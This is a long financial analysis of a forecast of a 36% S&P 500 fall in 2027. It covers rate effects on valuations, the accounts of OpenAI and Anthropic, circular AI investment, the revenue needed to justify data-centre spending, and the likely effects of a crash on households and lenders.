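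US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to the jobs report published on December 4. Economists had expected them to add 85,000 to 90,000. The government also lowered its job-growth figures for the previous two months by 78,000, and hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year, according to MarketPulse's *US payrolls fall by 6,000 in November*. Pay is rising more slowly than prices, so wages are unlikely to be driving inflation.

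The jobs report does not show that the economy is shrinking. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, though partly because people left the workforce. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month over three months. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua in *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that this is enough to keep unemployment steady when net immigration is close to zero. The economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter.

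Traders still saw a roughly 95% chance that the Fed would raise rates by a quarter of a point at its meeting on December 8 and 9. For 2027, they now expected two more increases instead of three, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That is still two more than Fed officials projected in September.

### How a higher yield lowers share prices

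The formula for valuing a growing company, applied earlier to uncertain growth, also shows the effect of higher yields:

price = dividend ÷ (required return − growth)

The required return is the yield on a safe government bond plus the equity risk premium, which is the extra return that investors want for the risk of owning shares. If the bond yield rises and nothing else changes, the required return rises by the same amount.

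A share might pay a dividend of $3 next year, growing 5% a year after that. If investors require a return of 8%, the share is worth $3 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05) = $100. If bond yields rise by half a point, investors require 8.5% and the share is worth $3 ÷ (0.085 − 0.05) = $85.71. The share loses 14% of its value even though the company earns and pays as much as before.

| Rise in bond yield | Gap | Price | Change |
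|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 points | $100 | |
| 0.25 points | 3.25 | $92 | −8% |
| 0.5 points | 3.5 | $86 | −14% |
| 1 point | 4.0 | $75 | −25% |
| 1.7 points | 4.7 | $64 | −36% |

For rates alone to cause a 36% fall, the 10-year yield would have to rise from about 5% to about 6.7%, close to its peak in January 2000. The index has already fallen since October, so it would now reach 5,000 with a 31% fall from its December 4 close. That would still require a yield of about 6.4%.

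These results depend heavily on the starting gap, which equals the dividend divided by the price. A gap of 3 points roughly matches what S&P 500 companies have paid out in recent years, as a share of the index's price, through dividends and share buybacks combined. Dividends alone come to little more than 1%. If the gap started at 1.2 points, a half-point rise in yields would lower the price by 29%.

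The formula also overstates the danger in two ways. First, it treats the rise in yields as permanent. If the required return in the example rose to 8.5% for five years and then returned to 8%, the share would lose only about 2%. Second, it holds growth fixed, while inflation tends to raise company revenues. If yields rise by a point because inflation is a point higher, and companies can raise their prices and dividends to match, the gap between the required return and growth stays the same. Share prices fall more when yields rise faster than expected inflation, or when companies can't pass on their costs.

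Companies whose profits lie far in the future lose the most value when investors require a higher return. If the required return rises from 8% to 8.5%, a payment due in two years loses about 1% of its present value, and one due in twenty years loses about 9%. AI companies that expect to earn their profits in the 2030s are therefore more exposed than a supermarket chain.

An unexpected rise of a quarter to half a percentage point in long-term yields could plausibly lower the index by 8% to 14%. The increases that traders already expect should do much less harm, because bond and share prices allow for them.

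### How little extra return shares offer

Investors cannot observe the equity risk premium directly, because it depends on what they expect shares to earn. The Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished puts it at around 1.1 percentage points over inflation-indexed government bonds, less than half its average since 2010. Simpler methods, such as the Bank of England's, give estimates from less than half a point to more than three points. The table uses the forward multiple of 17.7 from early November and Klement's cyclically adjusted multiple of 41, and assumes for illustration that inflation-indexed bonds yield 2%.

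| Profits used | Bond used | Profits ÷ price | Bond yield | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's forecast | Ordinary 10-year | 5.6% | 5.0% | 0.6 points |
| Next year's forecast | Inflation-indexed | 5.6% | 2.0% | 3.6 points |
| Ten-year average | Inflation-indexed | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.4 points |

The inflation-indexed bond is the better comparison, because company profits also tend to rise with prices. The result then depends most on which profit figure is used. Shareholders get a reasonable reward for their risk if the recent jump in profits lasts, and almost none if it reverses.

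A low premium leaves shares vulnerable if investors lose confidence. Suppose the premium rose from the column's 1.1 points back to 2.2, which is still below its average since 2010, while bond yields and profits stayed the same. The gap in the earlier example would widen from 3 points to 4.1, and the price would fall 27%. If bond yields also rose by half a point, the price would fall 35%, almost exactly what Klement predicted in October. Higher rates could therefore contribute to a crash of that size even if profits did not drop, but most of the fall would come from investors' loss of confidence.

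The two changes don't usually happen together, though. Frightened investors tend to buy government bonds, which lowers yields and limits the fall in share prices. Both would happen at once only if inflation or worries about government debt kept yields high during a panic.

### Earlier rate increases

Shares have sometimes risen for a long time while the Fed was raising rates.

| Period | Fed's rate | 10-year yield | S&P 500 |
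|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 to May 2000 | 4.75% to 6.5% | 5.8% to 6.4% | +7% |
| June 2004 to June 2006 | 1% to 5.25% | 4.6% to 5.2% | +12% |
| January to October 2022 | near 0% to just over 3% | 1.6% to 3.9% | −25% |

The first of these periods is the closest to Klement's forecast, because the Fed was raising rates during a technology boom. The index kept climbing for almost nine months after the first increase, until March 2000. It was only about 12% below its peak when the Fed began to cut rates in January 2001. It then lost another 42% by October 2002, while the Fed was cutting rates sharply. High rates may have helped end the boom, but they cannot explain most of the fall. Companies had built too much and profits had collapsed.

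Rising interest rates caused most of the fall in share prices in 2022. Inflation reached a forty-year high, and investors paid less for profits that had changed little. Technology shares fell further than the rest, as expected for shares whose value depends more on distant profits. The 10-year yield rose by 2.3 percentage points, which would have lowered prices by 43% in the earlier example, but the index fell only 25%. Investors probably expected much of the rise in rates to be temporary. If shares responded to yields as they did in 2022, the 10-year yield would have to rise by about 3.5 points, to above 8%, for prices to fall 36%. This is a rough estimate from a single case, but it suggests that the formula's 6.7% may be too low.

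Between 2004 and 2006 the Fed raised rates seventeen times while shares gained 12%. Profits were growing quickly, and the Fed had started from a very low rate. In the first nine months of 2026 the S&P 500 also rose despite higher yields, because profit forecasts grew by far more than the price-to-earnings multiple fell. If higher yields caused part of the fall in the multiple, they were already holding share prices back, and strong profits hid the effect. Shares would be less likely to rise despite the same yields in a year when profits disappointed.

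### Why rates might fall instead

The UBS strategists who expect the S&P 500 to keep rising also disagree with Klement about rates. 董 reports that in September they said markets were overestimating how high long-term rates would stay, and forecast that the Fed would start cutting in June 2027. The October inflation figures and the likely December increase weaken their case, while the weak jobs report, slow wage growth and cheaper oil support it. Fed officials also expected inflation to fall to 2.3% in 2027, although their median forecast included no rate cuts that year.

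If UBS is right and long-term yields fall by half a point because inflation is under control, the gap in the example narrows to 2.5 points and the share price rises 20%. Lower yields would also remove one of Klement's reasons for expecting a crash in 2027 and make borrowing cheaper for Oracle and the neoclouds, the companies least able to afford higher interest payments.

Rates could also fall if AI spending slumps. The roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 equals a little over 2% of the American economy, although some of it goes abroad. The companies compete with other buyers for electricians, power equipment, copper and memory chips, which adds to inflation. In September, Warsh listed strong business investment among the signs that the economy could withstand a higher rate. A sharp cut in data-centre building would free these workers and materials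 for other buyers and weaken the case for further rate increases. The hyperscalers would also sell fewer bonds, so lenders would accept lower yields.

Trading on December 4 looked like a small example of this. According to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026), technology shares lost more than 3.8% and the 10-year yield fell, yet most American shares rose, including homebuilders. A jobs report that morning probably caused most of the drop in yields, so the day is weak evidence about AI spending in particular. But it shows how lower rates can support the rest of the index while AI shares fall. Klement's target requires heavy losses among those other companies too, and falling yields would make such losses less likely.

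Rate cuts did not prevent the losses of 2001 and 2002, and the Fed would find it harder to cut quickly now, with inflation at 3.8%, than it did then, when inflation was below 3% for most of the period. A slump in AI spending would not reopen a shipping lane or reduce the US government's debt, and the Bloomberg column considers that debt a reason for yields to rise further. Shareholders would fare worst if AI spending fell while an oil shock or heavy government borrowing kept yields above 5%, because profits would be shrinking and the Fed could do little to help.

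## Whether AI's customers will pay enough

Cheaper loans would not save the AI boom if too few customers outside the industry pay for AI. These customers already pay far more than they did a year ago. Their money now covers the computing bills of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, still spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns. To justify the whole build-out, AI revenue would have to grow to many times today's level by 2030.

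### Following one dollar

The capex recycling that Perkins describes is easy to see in Amazon's dealings with Anthropic. In April 2026 Amazon committed another $25 billion of equity to Anthropic, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. One dollar can travel between them like this:

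1. Amazon pays Anthropic $1 for shares. Amazon records no expense, because it has swapped cash for an asset.
2. Anthropic pays the dollar to Amazon's AWS to rent computing power.
3. AWS reports $1 of sales. At its current margin of 39%, it also reports 39 cents of operating profit.
4. If Anthropic then raises money at a higher price per share, Amazon reports a gain on its stake. In the first quarter of 2026 these gains came to $16.8 billion before tax.

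Amazon's free cash flow also improves when Anthropic spends Amazon's investment on Amazon's services. Buying shares is not capex, so free cash flow excludes the money Amazon invests but includes that money when Anthropic spends it at Amazon.

This is not improper, and Anthropic does use the computers. But Amazon's sales have risen by a dollar without anyone outside the AI industry buying anything. According to 董, Perkins cites a finding by the Bank for International Settlements that more than 55% of the investment in AI companies comes from other AI companies.

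Adding up AI companies' revenues also counts some money from real customers more than once. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). At that rate, when a bank pays $1 to use Claude, Anthropic reports $1 of sales and its computing suppliers report another 58 cents. Together they report $1.58 of AI revenue from the bank's $1.

Circular money matters much less to a company whose customers pay its bills. Anthropic's revenue in the quarter was 1.72 times its computing costs, so it did not need Amazon's investment to pay Amazon for computing. OpenAI's revenue covered about 48% of its costs, and investors had to make up most of the rest.

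### The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic published its results in the prospectus for its November stock-market listing. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from news reports based on documents and interviews.

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0bn | $17.0bn |
| Change from previous quarter | almost +50% | +47% |
| Change from a year earlier | almost 3 times | 12 times |
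| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9bn | about +$2.5bn |
| Operating result | −$13.5bn | −$0.6bn |

The OpenAI figures come mainly from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), so the loss in the next row is larger, at $13.5 billion. OpenAI's adjusted loss was $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter.

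Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power ordered years ahead. The net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor guide to the business because about $21.9 billion of it, according to the research firm Sacra, reflects changes in the value of notes and other financing and used no cash.

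The two companies also count sales differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. This probably explains why OpenAI's annualized revenue seemed to drop from $70 billion in September to $50 billion in October. Annualized revenue projects the sales of a short period, such as a month, over a whole year. If OpenAI counted sales the way Anthropic does, its revenue would be about the same as Anthropic's.

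OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below its own plan, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The next set of results may not look alarming, because $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter. Even with no growth since September, fourth-quarter revenue would be 25% higher than third-quarter revenue. If the stall continues, it will become obvious only in the first quarter of 2027.

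Klement's forecast depends more on why OpenAI's revenue is flattening than on the revenue figure itself. Early users disliked GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, and Google and Amazon have released popular rivals. If OpenAI's customers have moved to those rivals, total demand for AI may be as strong as ever. But Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders also say customers have stopped increasing their spending. If other AI companies' customers do the same, the problem extends to the whole AI trade.

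OpenAI is unlikely to run out of money in 2027. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available, it would last almost three years at the current rate. But OpenAI is struggling to raise another $20 billion, even after lowering its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. It could respond by ordering less computing power long before it became insolvent, and that would probably make its suppliers' shares fall at once.

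Anthropic has committed to spend more than its current sales can support. Its commitments, nearly all for computing, total $895.4 billion, though $213.8 billion of that is cancellable or conditional. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a full year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. To keep computing at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $120 billion that year, 77% above the third-quarter pace. That is ambitious but believable, given that the company grew 47% in one quarter.

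### Whose orders fill the clouds' books

The main cloud businesses are growing quickly. AWS's third-quarter sales rose 39% from a year earlier to $46.0 billion, according to ServerNews' *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты* (2026). Sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Google Cloud's sales more than doubled to roughly $31 billion.

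Together the three sold about $39 billion more than a year earlier. Anthropic's computing costs rose by about $7.8 billion over the same period, so it can account for at most a fifth of the increase, even if it rented all its computing from these three. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), but the German site writes its articles with the help of AI, and the figure needs confirmation. If the figure is right, OpenAI paid Microsoft as much as it received from all its customers.

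The order backlogs depend more heavily on the two laboratories than current sales do. The three clouds had more than $1.6 trillion of orders in mid-2026, according to the Chinese site 中财网. Microsoft said in January that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has promised $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. Anthropic has also promised $100 billion or more to Amazon. These commitments add up to about $500 billion, close to a third of the three clouds' orders, though the clouds may not count all of it as backlog.

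That third of the backlogs shows only that two companies expect demand and hope to have the money when the bills arrive.

### How much revenue would be enough

Perkins says AI companies need annual revenue of $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion by 2030 to earn a reasonable return on current spending. He takes the range from several studies and puts it at about 14 times today's revenue, which implies that the industry now takes in around $180 billion to $215 billion a year. Revenue would have to nearly double every year for four years to reach that range.

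Any such estimate depends on three assumptions: how long the equipment lasts (n years), what return its owners require (r), and what share of revenue is left to pay for the equipment after electricity, staff and other costs (m). The calculation has two steps:

cash needed each year = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

revenue needed each year = cash needed ÷ m

Lenders use the first formula to set equal yearly payments on a loan. If data centres cost $1 trillion and last six years, and their owners require a 10% return, the owners need $230 billion of cash a year. If half of revenue is left to pay for the equipment, they need $459 billion of revenue a year.

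| Assumptions for $1 trillion of equipment | Cash needed a year | Revenue needed a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years, 10% return, 50% left | $230bn | $459bn |
| Same, but lasts 3 years | $402bn | $804bn |
| Same, but 30% left | $230bn | $765bn |
| Same, but 15% return | $264bn | $528bn |
| 3 years, 15% return, 30% left | $438bn | $1,460bn |
| 8 years, 5% return, 60% left | $155bn | $258bn |

The required return has the least effect on the revenue needed. Raising it from 10% to 15% adds only 15%, while halving the life of the equipment adds 75%. Klement's emphasis on interest rates therefore looks misplaced here. A new generation of chips that made the old ones worthless would do more damage than any likely rise in bond yields.

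The first row can be extended to 2030. If the hyperscalers spend $1 trillion a year from 2027 onwards, after about $400 billion in 2025 and $800 billion in 2026, they will have bought $5.2 trillion of equipment by the end of 2030. At $459 billion of annual revenue for each trillion of equipment, they would need about $2.4 trillion a year, just under Perkins's range.

The $2.4 trillion estimate of the AI revenue needed assumes that half of revenue can go towards the equipment, which is probably too much. Anthropic spends 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, and the owners of the computers have to pay for electricity and staff out of that. A smaller share for equipment would raise the revenue needed. But some of the equipment runs advertising, ordinary cloud services or Amazon's warehouses, so it doesn't need AI customers. If a third of the spending pays for itself in these ways,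 the AI revenue needed falls to $1.6 trillion.

By Perkins's figures, even $1.6 trillion is about eight times the industry's current revenue. If revenue grew 50% a year, an excellent rate for almost any other industry, it would reach about $1 trillion in 2030. The target is not absurd, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew more than fivefold in the past year. But growth that fast rarely lasts, and OpenAI's may already have stopped.

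### A few large customers and falling prices

Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its other large customers had no long-term contract, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Some investors have guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, tools for writing software. Both let users switch between models from several companies, so either could easily take its business elsewhere. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who calls the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers, however, are mostly firm.

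Anthropic has since become less dependent on its largest customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the top five brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The top two had supplied roughly that share the year before. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and it presumably cannot count on keeping that money.

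More worryingly, Perkins says that 1% of customers supply about 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of these are loss-making AI start-ups living on venture capital. If so, even much of the laboratories' customer revenue comes indirectly from investors. The 1% figure alone proves little, because Anthropic has about 40 million small customers, many of them presumably individuals who pay a few dollars a month, so any group of business customers will be a tiny share of the total. Sacra reports that the 11,900 customers who spend at least $100,000 a year supply 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. These figures don't show how many of those customers make a profit, which is the important question.

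Price cuts and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, or 5% of its second-quarter sales. OpenAI's third-quarter recovery was partly due to "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Chinese companies add to the pressure by publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. Perkins says these models are gaining market share quickly and could turn AI into a commodity. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. Sellers of closed models can charge extra for that lead, but many tasks don't need the newest model.

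Lower prices hurt the laboratories' profits quickly. If a laboratory charges $1 for work that costs it 58 cents in computing, it has 42 cents left for everything else. After a 20% price cut, it has 22 cents, about half as much. It can recover by making its models more efficient or by selling far more. The hyperscalers are less exposed because open-weight models also need computers to run on. A business that replaces Claude with a Chinese open-weight model may well rent the computing power to run it from Amazon.

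### What businesses get for their money

The best argument for rapid growth in revenue is that AI can do much more than it could a year ago. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time. In its November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR said this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours now, though METR has since moved to new and harder tasks.

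Skilled work that takes 27 hours costs $2,160 at $80 an hour. An AI agent that does that work successfully half the time would be worth trying at $200 an attempt, if checking the results is cheap. Businesses can therefore spend much more on AI than on ordinary software, which usually costs them tens of dollars per employee a month. But METR tests AI mostly on software tasks, and the work in many other jobs is harder to check.

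Business use has grown along with these abilities. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half its revenue. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying for Microsoft's Copilot assistant by use grew by more than 75% in a quarter, while use of paid credits for AI agents on GitHub, its site for programmers, more than doubled. Microsoft has not given the starting figures, so these percentages are better evidence that use is growing than of how much money it brings in.

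Customers can use more AI without being satisfied with it. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described "sticker shock" among companies facing large AI bills. It cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies, from which the consultancy Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% in the following quarter, so the complaints did not stop customers from buying more. Some may have been running trials they will later cut back, which usage-based billing makes easy.

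Demand for AI is therefore real and growing fast, and nothing in the evidence suggests that it is largely confined to the industry. The evidence is much less clear on whether customers will pay enough for the people who financed the data centres to earn a worthwhile return.

### Useful cables, ruined investors

Investors can lose heavily on a technology that succeeds, as they did after telecom companies borrowed huge sums in the late 1990s to lay fibre-optic cables for the internet. Many of these companies relied on a claim, spread by the network company WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year.

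Traffic that doubles every year grows to eight times its original level in three years, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows to almost 2,000 times. The companies had built for something closer to the faster rate, and better equipment was meanwhile letting each strand of fibre carry far more data, so prices collapsed. Equipment makers such as Lucent lost sales, and also lost money they had lent customers to buy their products. Perkins says Nvidia is making such loans now.

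Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network of undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Internet traffic kept growing throughout the crash, and the cheap cables later helped online video and cloud computing spread. Users and new companies got most of the benefit because they had not paid what the cables cost to build.

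AI companies could repeat this even if their revenue triples. If they build for a fourteenfold increase and get a fivefold one, there will be far too many data centres, and competition will push prices down towards the cost of running them.

The comparison with the telecom boom has limits. Most of the new fibre lay unused in 2001, whereas all three big cloud providers are short of capacity (Sean, 2026, *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*). The four largest hyperscalers also have older businesses to absorb their losses, which most telecom builders lacked. Fibre lasts for decades, but an AI chip may be worth little after six years. A glut would therefore clear sooner, but whoever bought the equipment cheaply would have less time to profit from it.

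Most companies in the S&P 500 buy AI or could buy it, so a price war would lower their costs while reducing the profits of the companies that sell it. Banks and retailers would keep some of those savings, though competition would force them to pass some on to their customers. A glut could therefore lead to heavy losses on AI stocks without pulling the index down to 5,000, unless the collapse in spending also caused a recession.

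## What a 36% fall would do to the economy

A 36% fall in the S&P 500 would probably push the United States into a recession, mostly because households would cut their spending. The recession would look more like the mild one of 2001 than the crisis of 2008, unless banks and other large lenders also got into trouble.

### Worst since 2008?

Klement says the crash could be the worst since 2008. A fall to his target would be about two percentage points larger than any since then. The table combines index levels from Yardeni Research with durations from Hartford Funds' *10 Worst Market Drawdowns Since the 1960s*, and excludes dividends.

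| Fall | Peak | Low | Loss | Peak to low | Low back to old peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotcom bust, 2000–02 | 1,527 | 777 | 49% | 31 months | 56 months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–09 | 1,565 | 677 | 57% | 17 months | 49 months |
| Pandemic, 2020 | 3,386 | 2,237 | 34% | 1 month | 5 months |
| Inflation, 2022 | 4,797 | 3,577 | 25% | 9 months | 15 months |
| Klement's target | about 7,830 | 5,000 | 36% | about 15 months | unknown |

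The index has fallen by 20% or more only twice since the financial crisis, so to be the "worst since 2008" a fall only has to be worse than those two. The predicted fall is far smaller than the 2007 to 2009 fall and about the same as the one from 1968 to 1970. The index could fall by more than 36%, because 5,000 is a forecast for a single day and it might go lower before then.

Recovery times varied much more than the losses did. Investors were back to even six months after the 2020 peak, as governments and central banks poured money into the economy, but it took them more than seven years after the 2000 peak.

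The size of a share-price fall is also a poor guide to the damage to the economy. The CFA Institute notes that the bear market of the early 2000s was among the longest and deepest, yet output shrank less than in any other bear market that came with a recession. The economy did much worse from 1980 to 1982, but shares fell only 27% because they were already cheap. Shares fell 34% in 1987, and no recession followed until 1990. Shares are expensive today, so they could lose a third of their value in a fairly mild recession.

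### Why loan losses do more harm

When share prices fall, investors who bought without borrowing are poorer but have no debt to repay. A bank, however, lends mostly money that it owes to others. Suppose it has $100 of loans, financed with $92 from depositors and other creditors and $8 from its shareholders. If $4 of the loans go bad, the bank still owes $92, so the shareholders' $8 shrinks to $4. To get back to $8 for every $100 of loans, the bank has to raise new capital or cut its lending from $96 to $50. A $4 loss can therefore reduce credit to other businesses and home buyers by $46. A $9 loss would make the bank insolvent. In 2008 many banks suffered losses like these at the same time.

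Perkins, the TS Lombard economist, expects an AI crash to do much less damage, causing a recession comparable to those of 1990 and 2001. In his scenario, as reported by 董, the S&P 500 falls 30% and shareholders lose about $20 trillion. American output ends up about 2 percentage points lower, some 800,000 jobs tied to data-centre construction disappear, and lenders lose between $125 billion and $190 billion. Klement forecasts a deeper fall, of 36%, so the damage would probably exceed Perkins's figures.

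### Households

People whose shares have gone up feel less need to save, so they spend more. Economists call this the wealth effect, and falling share prices have the opposite effect. In Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026), Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, said that falling markets could make shareholders more cautious.

Economists disagree about how much spending changes for each dollar of wealth gained or lost. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, argues that the change has been about 1 cent since the pandemic. The consultancy RSM, in *The Real Economy*, puts it at 1.18 cents. Federal Reserve economists estimated 2.6 cents for 2019, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, uses the conventional figure of 3 cents, and Ma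 (2025) reports an estimate of 5 cents.

The whole American stock market is worth around $80 trillion, by the estimate in Baker's *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (2026). A 36% fall would destroy $28.8 trillion of that. Americans spend about $22.5 trillion a year, which gives the following range:

| Spending lost per dollar | Yearly cut in spending | Share of consumer spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $288bn | 1.3% |
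| 2.6 cents | $749bn | 3.3% |
| 3 cents | $864bn | 3.8% |
| 5 cents | $1,440bn | 6.4% |

These figures are somewhat too high, because foreigners own part of the market. Jared Bernstein, another former White House economist, writes in his newsletter econjared that the effect on spending builds up over several years. If households took two years to make the 3.3% cut, their spending would grow about 1.7 points a year more slowly. It grew 2.5% in the year to September, so it would still grow slightly, but it would shrink if households cut 5 cents for each dollar of wealth they lost.

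Furman's evidence is that consumer spending is not unusually high as a share of the economy, although stock prices have risen enormously in five years. If people never spent their gains, they have little to cut when the gains disappear. Baker suspects that the statistics hide part of the effect, because people may think of buying a home as spending while the national accounts treat it as investment. The dispute is unresolved, and the size of the effect matters more than any other number in this part of the argument. If households cut spending by 1 cent per dollar of lost wealth, they could not cause a recession alone, but at 3 cents they could come close.

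*An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn on Econbrowser, is more reassuring, but it considers a much smaller fall. Chinn found that if shares failed to recover from their losses in early November, lower household spending would not by itself make the economy shrink. Those losses came to about $3 trillion, roughly a tenth of what Klement's forecast implies. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, studied falls of 25%, 35% and 50%. They call the resulting drops in spending "sizable by historical standards" and find that spending now responds more strongly to share prices than it used to. This can be true even if each dollar lost has a smaller effect on spending, because shares now make up 31% of households' net worth, compared with 26% in 2000.

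Lower spending would also bring Klement's target closer, because shops, airlines and banks would lose profits if their richest customers cut back.

### Data-centre construction

Perkins expects American technology investment, as a share of the economy, to be about 3 percentage points higher by early 2028 than in 2023. His scenario reverses that whole increase. The loss of output is smaller than 3 points because much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $60 on imported chips, only $40 adds to American output. Cancelling the project lowers output by $40 in America and by $60 in the chipmaking countries.

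Chinn thinks a fall in imports could offset nearly all of the lost investment, though his figures leave out building construction. The Economist also expects the drop in household spending to be much larger than the loss of AI investment. It estimates in The Nightly's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark* that a fall like the dotcom bust would reduce spending by 1.6% of GDP.

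Perkins's total of 2 points looks low beside these figures. At 2.7 cents per dollar, a $20 trillion loss would reduce household spending by $540 billion, or more than 1.5% of GDP. Either his total includes that reduction and leaves very little for lost construction, or it excludes it and the combined damage would be larger than 2 points. However, the International Monetary Fund's latest forecast contains an estimate close to his.

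Data-centre building supports about 500,000 American jobs now, and Perkins expects 800,000 by the end of 2027. Losing all 800,000 would raise the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point, before any effect on other employers. Jeffrey Korzenik, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, told Marketplace that a serious fall in the stock market could make even unrelated manufacturers put off investing in equipment such as robots.

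In June, Bloomberg Economics modelled a milder crash, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. It assumed that the S&P 500 falls 20%, companies pause data-centre construction and lenders charge riskier borrowers more. If that happened in early 2027, American growth for the year would be 1.5 percentage points below the expected 2% or so, and output would shrink for two quarters in a row. Taiwan would lose about 4% of its output and South Korea more than 2%, since both depend on selling chips. The worldwide loss in the first year would be about $1.6 trillion.

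A 36% fall would be nearly twice as deep as the one in this model, so American output would probably shrink over the full year unless Furman is right about household spending.

### Lenders

To estimate credit losses, Perkins assumes that AI-related debt will reach about $2.9 trillion by the end of 2027 and that about a quarter of it is at risk. Perkins also assumes that 35% of that quarter will default between 2028 and 2030, and that lenders will recover between 25% and 50% of what the defaulting companies owe.

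$2.9 trillion × 0.25 × 0.35 = $254 billion in default

$254 billion × 0.50 = $127 billion lost, if lenders recover half

$254 billion × 0.75 = $190 billion lost, if they recover a quarter

The share at risk is the least certain of these. Companies other than the hyperscalers will owe about $2.1 trillion of the total: $545 billion in bonds, $920 billion in bank loans and $650 billion in private credit (loans from investment funds). If all of that were at risk, with the same rates of default and recovery, lenders would lose $370 billion to $555 billion. Perkins also estimates that AI companies have another $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion of obligations that do not appear as debt, such as Meta's guarantee for its Louisiana campus. Some of those could also lead to losses.

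Even $555 billion is less than 3% of what shareholders would lose in the same scenario, but it could do more harm per dollar, for the reason the bank example shows.

### 2001 or 2008?

Perkins expects a mild recession for three reasons. Private borrowing has grown far less than it did before 2008, the Federal Reserve has room to cut rates, and cheaper loans would help people hurt by high rates, such as poorer households and home buyers. After the dotcom bust, rate cuts set off a housing boom. Bloomberg Economics also considers 2000 a better comparison than 2008, and expects more defaults but no collapse of the financial system.

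Albert Edwards, a strategist at the French bank Société Générale, thinks the outcome could be worse than 2008. Newser's *He Called Dot-Com Bubble Bust, Says AI Boom Will 'End in Tears'* (2025) summarises his reasons:

- Profits are inflated as well as share prices, so both could fall together.
- The Fed was about to cut rates. Rate increases usually end bubbles, and without them this one could grow larger.
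- The economy depends more than ever on rich people, who own most of the shares.
- Loose monetary policy has also pushed up house prices, and private equity is in trouble.
- Government debt could eventually cause runaway inflation.

Edwards gave these reasons in November 2025, and the one about the Fed no longer applies because the Fed is now raising rates. He also calls himself a "perma bear", and some of the disasters he predicted in the past never happened. His own bank expects the S&P 500 to rise in 2027.

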